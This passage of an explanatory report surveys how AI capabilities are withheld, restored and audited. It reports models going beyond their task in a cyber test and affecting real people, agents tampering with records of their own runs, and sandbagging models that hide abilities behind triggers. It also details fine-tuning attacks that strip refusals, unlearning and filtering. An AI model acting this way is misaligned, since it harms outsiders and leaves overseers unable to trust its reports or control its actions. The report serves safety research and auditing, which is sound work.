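However, this was a weak attacker, with only half a million tokens, about 1.3% of the text from which the baseline learned each subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model. The result shows that a small amount of fine-tuning revives little of what GRAM removed, but it doesn't show that the removal is permanent.

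GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it needs less training computation. A developer that wants five profiles, one without any restricted subject and four with one each, has to train five filtered models. GRAM produces all five in a single run, with one fifth of the computation. Filtering would take 16 runs to produce all 16 profiles.

GRAM saves training compute only when a developer wants several profiles. A developer that plans to sell only one restricted model can filter the data once and use about as much training compute as GRAM would. GRAM also makes the finished model somewhat larger, because the model stores the modules.

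### LoRA adapters as a simpler alternative

Like GRAM, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can produce several profiles with little computation. It freezes a finished model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that adjusts the model's calculations. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, then trained one adapter for each restricted subject. They gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module and kept the total computation the same.

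At 800 million parameters, the two methods performed about equally well on general text, on kept and removed subjects, and against the fine-tuning attack. The experiment suited LoRA because it used small amounts of restricted text and trained on that text only once. LoRA adapters may work less well for a subject that takes much more training to learn.

GRAM modules worked better together than LoRA adapters did. With all four modules active, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although training had never activated more than one module at a time. With all four LoRA adapters active, performance fell in every category. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better.

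The difference seems to come from the order of training, not the shape of the add-on. In a separate test on 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA-style adapters and the later add-ons as small MLPs. Changing the shape made little difference under either training method.

LoRA may be the better choice for a developer that wants to ship a restricted model and sell one extra subject at a time. It is simpler, and if the labels are right, the main model never trains on restricted text, whereas GRAM's core learned from half of the restricted batches. GRAM makes more sense for customers who need several subjects together, or for a developer that does not trust its labels.

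### When half the labels are missing

Filtering and routing both depend on identifying which texts belong to a restricted subject. Developers train on too much text for people to read, so they usually sort it with classifiers, which make mistakes. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as it would from any other text.

Roland and colleagues simulated this by removing the labels from half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated all unlabelled text as general. For GRAM, they switched on and trained the core and every module whenever a batch had no label. They also made the modules smaller and the core slightly narrower, because GRAM needed these changes to perform well.

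With the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Lower scores here mean more thorough removal. On general text GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99, so GRAM's removal was much more thorough than filtering's, but its general performance was slightly worse.

The likely reason is absorption. Once the virology module has learned from labelled papers, it already helps to predict the unlabelled ones, and most of what the network learns from them seems to go into the same module. Shilov and colleagues had found direct signs of this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine Spanish to a small part of the network but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed that part, the model's remaining Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000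 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though they tested only up to 64 million parameters.

This is GRAM's strongest result against filtering, but labels missing in practice might be harder to handle than those missing in this experiment. Half of each subject still had correct labels, so the modules had good examples of everything they were meant to absorb. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, it might recognise virology in journal articles but miss nearly all of it in forum posts or lecture transcripts. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

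### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A method that works on small models may fail on large ones, so Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data with model size, following a standard rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation, and kept the restricted text at 1% of the general text. At every size they measured the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects.

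GRAM and LoRA stayed close to data filtering throughout. Compute ratios on removed subjects also fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models gain mostly general language skill from any text, while large models learn more subject-specific knowledge that they can't get from other text.

These scores are relative to a baseline that also improves with size. In absolute terms, the larger models were better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A regulator worried about how a model could help an attacker would care about absolute performance, so the falling ratio is less reassuring than it looks.

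The larger models also seemed harder to attack, but the test was weaker for them because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the smallest model's training text on each restricted subject, and about 0.2% of the largest model's. Anthropic describes bypassing the protection as relatively more difficult and expensive at larger sizes. This is true of the test, but an attacker trying to restore a larger model's capability would presumably collect more text.

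The 5-billion-parameter result has two further weaknesses. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at smaller sizes, so they could not measure how much the results at the larger sizes vary by chance. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combined gradients from different batches. Under the earlier procedure, general text had diluted what each module learned, and they had compensated by training on restricted text three or four times as often. The change fixed the dilution, but they kept the extra training, so the model scored unusually well on virology. They recommend disregarding that jump.

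### Turning a module back on

Roland and colleagues also tried settings between off and on. They took the 800-million-parameter models and multiplied one module's output by a weight *t* before adding it to the core's:

h_out = core(x) + *t* × module(x)

At *t* = 0 the module has no effect, and at *t* = 1 it is fully on. As *t* increased, performance on the module's subject climbed steadily to about the baseline level. Virology reached a compute ratio of about 0.98. Performance on general text hardly changed at any setting.

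For the question of dormant capabilities, this matters more than the training savings. Changing one number fully restored the module that fine-tuning on half a million tokens could not replace. This required no virology text, training or understanding of how the module worked. Ablation therefore leaves the capability intact and easy to switch back on.

The fine-tuning results apply to an attacker who has the core but not the module. They would be irrelevant to an attacker who had copied the whole file, including the module. If a developer published an ablated model whose file still contained the module, quoting those results would be misleading, because an attacker could switch the module back on.

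Deleting a module also removes its switch, leaving the equivalent of the Apache's empty radar mounting. GRAM's core was trained to work with modules and needs no changes to accept one, whereas an Apache without a radar also needed stronger engines before it could carry one properly.

That good fit also means that anyone who obtained a copy of the deleted virology module could add it back to the core it was trained with. At two bytes per parameter, the module for the 800-million-parameter model would be about 100 megabytes, small enough to send in a few e-mails. A developer that deletes modules from its public model but keeps them for approved customers therefore has to guard those files as carefully as the lock on an ablated model. Only destroying every copy would remove the risk, but then the developer could no longer sell the capability.

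A developer can also leave the module's place in the file and overwrite its weights with zeros, as Shilov and colleagues did. They call this ablation too, but it has the same effect as deletion, because turning on a module full of zeros adds nothing. An inspector therefore needs to know whether the developer set the module's weights to zero or only its switch.

### Six million removable articles

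In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a related method at about the same time, but for removing individual sources, for example after a copyright complaint. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and made each of its roughly six million articles separately removable.

Ghosal and colleagues gave each layer 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks, because six million separate modules would have made the model enormous. They assigned each article a random set of 100 sinks. The shared neurons tended to store facts that appeared in many articles, while each article's sinks stored facts that appeared only in that article.

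When the researchers switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the first article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning restored the switched-off material no faster than it taught the books to a model that had never been trained on them.

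Switching off and deleting are different operations here too. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can either stop using an article's sinks or permanently set their weights to zero. They tested the first option. The second would be hard to apply widely because articles share sinks. If each article has 100 sinks chosen at random from 8,000, deleting one article would remove on average 1.25% of every other article's sinks. Deleting 55 articles would remove about half of each remaining article's sinks, since 0.9875⁵⁵ is about 0.5. GRAM's modules do not overlap, so a developer can delete one without damaging the others, but GRAM can have far fewer modules.

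Both methods also require the developer to decide in advance what it may want to remove. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a removal request that does not match a source defined before training. A developer that built a GRAM model with a virology module and later became worried about toxicology would have no toxicology module to switch off. Japan's navy faced the same limit when it wanted more missile cells than the first Mogami-class hulls had room for.

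### Entangled subjects and later training

GRAM sorts knowledge by subject, but developers of commercial models mostly want to sort it by use. The papers for the cybersecurity module covered cryptography, networks and operating systems as well as security, so switching the module off would hamper both network engineers and attackers. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible for some subjects with any method.

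Roland and colleagues also ended their experiments before the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product, and they do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. For example, if developers trained the model on conversations about medicine with the virology module on, some virology knowledge might move into the core.

A follow-up from October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), shows that gradient routing can at least work at this later stage. Ward, Hu and colleagues used it to confine cheating on training tasks to a set of added parameters, which they then removed. In their main experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, this cut cheating nearly to zero. But they added the removable parameters to an ordinary finished model, so the work does not show whether modules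 from pre-training would survive the same treatment. A summary of the project, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

All of GRAM's scores measure how well the models predict text. A model that predicts virology papers badly is probably also bad at virology, because models that predict text better usually do better on practical tasks. But Roland and colleagues did not ask the models to plan an experiment or find a software flaw, and most of the models were too small to do either well. They also have not tested GRAM on a leading model. The experiments therefore cannot show how much removing a module would hinder someone trying to misuse one.

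Removing knowledge from the weights also does not stop a user from supplying it. After Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves or keep learning after release. Someone replied that it would, because a user would have to feed the model large amounts of virology, which takes time and computing power, and the developer of a hosted model could watch for it. The developer loses that ability if the user runs the model on their own computer. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness, and recommend it as one layer of protection among several.

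## Experiments on restoring a withheld capability

Changing one number restored GRAM's virology module. Restoring a capability withheld in another way usually requires further training. Researchers measure the effort in examples, tokens, computing time or training steps (a step is one update of the weights). Their figures range from a single example to more than 300 million tokens. Much of this range comes from differences in how the capability was withheld, how hard the researchers tried to restore it and what they counted as success.

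### Unlearned facts that come back

Unlearning costs far less than training a new model on filtered data, but it may hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of erasure. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has erased the answer, the weights should show no trace of it. They should be just what they would have been if the other year had been correct, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

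I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can work out the answer from the weights, however much effort they put in.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning. They collected largely unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

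The researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. After retraining, the model's accuracy on the 157 facts was at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same retraining. In one test on historical dates, stronger unlearning cut the model's accuracy to 25% on material it was supposed to keep, but retraining still recovered most of the dates.

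The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so these methods had removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, an experiment that teaches a model something new and then removes it will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

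A low recovery rate would not prove erasure either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The method also does not work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest.

Other experiments needed even less effort. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless subjects that stand in for dangerous ones. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities suppressed by RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal signals on a subject. Researchers also raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7% without changing its weights. The model's accuracy before unlearning was 64.4%.

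*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still cites the 88% figure to describe leading methods, though it also presents a method that allows less recovery after retraining. Some newer claims of robustness rest on very weak tests. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), for example, a model's unlearning score fell only from 7.01 to 6.56 after fine-tuning on 15 examples, but Deeb and Roger used about 40 times as many.

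### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in what they could quickly learn to do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with 100-million-parameter models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were nearly identical on both Korean and English text.

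Judged by outputs, this is the best result unlearning could achieve. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Training on outputs rewards a model for behaving as if it lacks an ability. Small changes to the weights can achieve that while leaving most of the ability in place, so further training only has to undo those changes.

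A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, because the third model had never contained any Korean. Many developers already use this kind of copying, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models.

Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled the result into a new one. The new model learned the behavior the old one still showed, but not the capabilities that unlearning had only suppressed. In the best cases, it resisted retraining nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

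Distilling into a completely new model takes a lot of computation. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues partly randomised the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy, from nothing at 0 to all of the old weights at 1. A higher α gave more resistance but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

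The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge, but the model's score on a general test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model originally. A developer with more data and computing power might do better, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

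### Models locked with a password

Elicitation methods are hard to judge on an unlearned model, because nobody knows how much knowledge is left to find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

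For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the withheld capability. Recovery on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others, even when each subject had its own password.

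The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and contained many mistakes, the locked models often stayed well below their full ability, no matter how many were used. This is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes in code. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

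Fine-tuning had created these locks and might have made them unusually weak. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the lock from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

Later researchers built harder test cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a locked model with a second defence called circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal signals as well as its answers when the password is missing. All these locks are artificial, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed during training.

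### Two hundred bytes of training

The amount of training a model needs to perform well on a task can help show whether it already had the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability the model has from teaching one it lacks. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it may start with the same score, but the one with the hidden ability should need far less new information to improve.

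In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how few parameters need to be trained to elicit a model's latent capabilities. They used ordinary pre-trained models, not deliberately locked ones. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

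At two bytes each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. That is far too little to explain how to answer science questions, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. By comparison, the team that restored image generation to Chameleon retrained nearly 40 million parameters, though it was not trying to retrain as few as possible.

*Bits That Count* measures how much information a model absorbs in training that also helps it with new examples. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. A capability may therefore take little training to unlock, even if the released model shows no sign of it.

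### Leaving the subject out of training

Data filtering has held up much better, because there is little to elicit from a model that never learned the subject. In the largest detailed test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

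O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of scientific text the filters had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering also remained effective when the fine-tuning was unrelated to biology, whereas circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working.

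The attack still required few resources. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used less than 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. But this protection could be temporary, because one group could collect the text and share it.

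Filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

The extra danger is limited because someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the weakness could even be useful in a hosted model, since a developer could filter a subject out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database on it.

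Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Removing toxic text does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, and in some experiments it made the model easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, but can be rude without having read any particular document. They also trained models on false information about dangerous biology to try to make the true information harder to learn, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

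These results all come from fairly weak models. O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to hold conversations and tested them on factual questions rather than practical tasks.

### Filtering undone by 100,000 tokens

A newer experiment seems to contradict these results. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, leaving out the 20% of the text with the most medical content. They then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took only 100,000 tokens.

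Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppression during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens needed to undo each method's effect.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
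| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made filtering about three times as hard to undo in the smallest model and 20 times as hard in the largest. Unlearning after training added little at any size. Suppression had a more limited benefit on medical exam questions. By the end of a longer attack on the two largest models, the suppressed models were no better protected than those with token filtering. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

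The gap between 100,000 tokens here and 305 million in the work of O'Brien and colleagues comes at least partly from how each study defined success. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine mostly from web pages, so it was probably not very good at predicting research papers. A filtered model could catch up with it quickly by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which take longer to learn. The difference in baselines would also help explain why half a million tokens restored little of what GRAM had removed, since GRAM's baseline had trained on the same kind of papers the attacker used.

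Token-level filtering comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also considers how a developer could restore the missing material. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer, who would not have to start from scratch, but still quite expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's experiments, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

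### Refusals in 21 open-weight models

Most open-weight models still rely heavily on refusal training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them, with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use.

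Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals. In a smaller test on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, training on 64 harmful examples produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering. The best of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected version. Hossain and colleagues also showed that results can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. After a weak attack, one model scored 0.07 with a carefully tuned defence called Booster and 0.56 without it. After a full-strength attack, every version they tried scored at least 0.82.

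Inventors of defences against tampering often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by other people, the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers fine-tune a model as an attacker would before they release its weights. But Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

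### How much effort each method withstood

The table compares the main results, but its rows are not a strict ranking because the researchers used different models, subjects, budgets and definitions of success. Fine-tuning attacks mainly concern open-weight models. The password experiments also matter to developers of hosted models, who can use the same techniques to find out what their own models can do.

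| How the capability was withheld | Effort tested | What returned | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (Hossain and colleagues) | Nine kinds of tampering, with repeated attempts at each; 64 examples for the larger models | Help with harmful requests, in every model | Open-weight |
| Password lock (Greenblatt and colleagues) | One to a few hundred good examples | Most of the hidden performance | Both |
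| Unlearning (Deeb and Roger) | 628 facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy on other facts learned in pre-training | Open-weight |
| Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 500 steps on very small models | The removed skill, but more slowly; in the best cases, about as slowly as with filtering | Open-weight |
| Data filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 100,000 tokens | Prediction of medical papers at the level of an unfiltered model | Open-weight |
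| Data filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.09 million tokens | The same level of prediction | Open-weight |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens, about 34 processor-hours | Limited recovery of biology knowledge | Open-weight |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | Correct answers to most questions | Both |

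## What audits can and cannot establish

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, unlike the researchers who restored withheld capabilities. Anyone who wants assurance about a product's dormant features needs to know whether each declared feature exists as the developer describes it, whether it is off and who could turn it on, and whether the product contains anything undeclared. With enough access from the developer, auditors can use records and tests to answer the questions about declared features fairly well. In controlled trials where they searched for undeclared features, skilled auditors have missed planted ones and wrongly flagged harmless models.

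### Testing a feature on and off

An audit of declared features starts with an inventory. The inventory for an AI system should cover the main model and everything else that affects what a user can reach, including modules, classifiers, fallback models, feature flags and tool connections. For each dormant feature, it should state where the feature is stored, what keeps it off and who can change that. DO-178C already requires something similar of aircraft software developers, as do the ESRB's disclosure rules of game publishers.

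The developer's inventory is unverified until an auditor checks it. An auditor with the source code can search for flags that the developer left out of the inventory, but has to rely on testing to find capabilities in the weights.

The auditor should test the model with each feature on and with it off. A low score with the feature off means little unless the same test gives a high score with it on, because the test may be bad at measuring the feature. The auditor also needs a comparison with a model that never had the feature, as in the GRAM experiments.

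An auditor can test a hosted model for a dormant capability by sending it questions, but the developer has to provide a version without the usual restrictions. Anthropic did this when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. Turning on a dangerous capability to measure it can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI ran the model with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests.

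Testing random requests can only put an upper bound on how often a disabled feature can be reached. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all fail to reach it, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such requests would succeed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and someone trying to unlock the feature will not choose requests at random. The auditor therefore also needs people to try to unlock it, including by fine-tuning if the model's weights are open.

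### Hashes, logs and keys

A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hashes of the files it tested, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check that they have the same files. At Knight Capital, comparing hashes of the router's code across its eight servers would have exposed the server that the technician missed.

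A matching hash shows only that two files are the same, not that either is safe. The auditor also has to hash the right files. If a GRAM model keeps the switch for its virology module in a separate settings file, the hash of the weights will be the same whether the module is on or off. Harmless changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, alter the hash, and the auditor then has to repeat at least some of the tests.

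Access logs record who used a feature or changed its settings. For Mythos 5, an auditor could compare the accounts that reached the model with the list of approved organisations. But an administrator who can turn on a feature may also be able to delete the log entry, so logs are better evidence if a separate team keeps them. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring. Logs also don't cover anything that happens outside the logged system, such as someone running a stolen copy of a module on their own computer.

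To find out who could turn a feature on, the auditor has to establish who holds the passwords and cryptographic keys used to approve users, change settings or decrypt stored modules. The auditor can check whether one employee could turn the feature on alone, and ask someone without permission to try to do so. The auditor also needs to know who can copy the model and its modules, unless the files are encrypted.

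### Proving which version is running

A developer could show an auditor one version of a hosted model and serve another to customers, by mistake or on purpose. An auditor can compare the two by sending the same questions to the audited copy and through an ordinary customer account. This can reveal a different model or a missing classifier, but it can't show whether the developer deleted a module or only switched it off.

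Remote attestation gives stronger evidence. A security chip in the server records the hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that the operator cannot extract. The auditor or customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the audited version. The method requires suitable servers and trust in the chip's manufacturer. It must also link the signature to the customer's session, or the developer could attest one server and send the requests to another.

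| Check | What it can establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What the developer says is present | The developer's records; source code and files to check them |
| Tests with the feature on and off | Whether the feature works and the switch has an effect | Questions, plus an unrestricted version; weights for fine-tuning attacks |
| File hashes | Whether two copies are identical | The files; for a hosted model, the servers |
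| Access logs | Who used or changed the feature through recorded routes | Servers, or logs kept by someone independent |
| Control of keys | Who could turn the feature on | Servers, staff records and procedures |
| Remote attestation | Which files a server loaded | Servers with suitable chips |

Audit findings don't automatically carry over to a new release. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 are useful background for Mythos 5.1, but they don't show that the newer model's safeguards work equally well.

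### Auditing games

Researchers plant undeclared features in models to measure how well auditors find them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in which the target was a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* adapted the idea to sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. It also added decoys, which were harmless models designed to look suspicious.

One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless its prompt began with a string of otherwise unused tokens. Oak did badly only on hacking tasks, and indenting the list of tools by two spaces instead of the usual four restored its full performance. The other three models were decoys. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that was doing badly. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and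 Arabic while reasoning, and Baobab used too many double negatives.

The team of three or four auditors received the weights, the test transcripts and a weaker model that they knew was honest. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging they assigned to each model.

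| Model | True state | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. They wrongly accused all three honest models of hiding abilities in the first phase, and two of them in the second. After the first phase they wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding its abilities on most of the tests.

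Fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, as earlier work on password-locked models would suggest. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking tasks or on Yew. If the concern is a dangerous capability, what a model can do after such training is probably more useful to know than whether it was sandbagging, and it is easier to find out.

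The game was deliberately hard. In an easier trial, where the other team made little effort to fool them, the auditors missed only one of the sandbagging models, despite having just 40 person-hours. Neither result gives a reliable error rate, because there were only ten models and one team of auditors. In real audits, the developer may not want to build decoys.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger set of tests that used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in a 70-billion-parameter model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 versions. The agent investigated each version and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

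With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the target's internal signals helped less than expected. They did worse overall than the best tools without that access, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour got into a model therefore can't tell which of these results applies.

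Allowing ten guesses also makes these rates look better than they would in a real audit. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one scored as highly as an agent that described the right behaviour well ten times. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all nine false leads. The planted behaviours were also habits, some of which appeared in ordinary conversation, whereas a locked capability might never appear until someone supplied the password.

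### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger. It lets the model write freely and searches the output for pieces of the trigger, on the theory that the model has memorised some of the text used to plant it.

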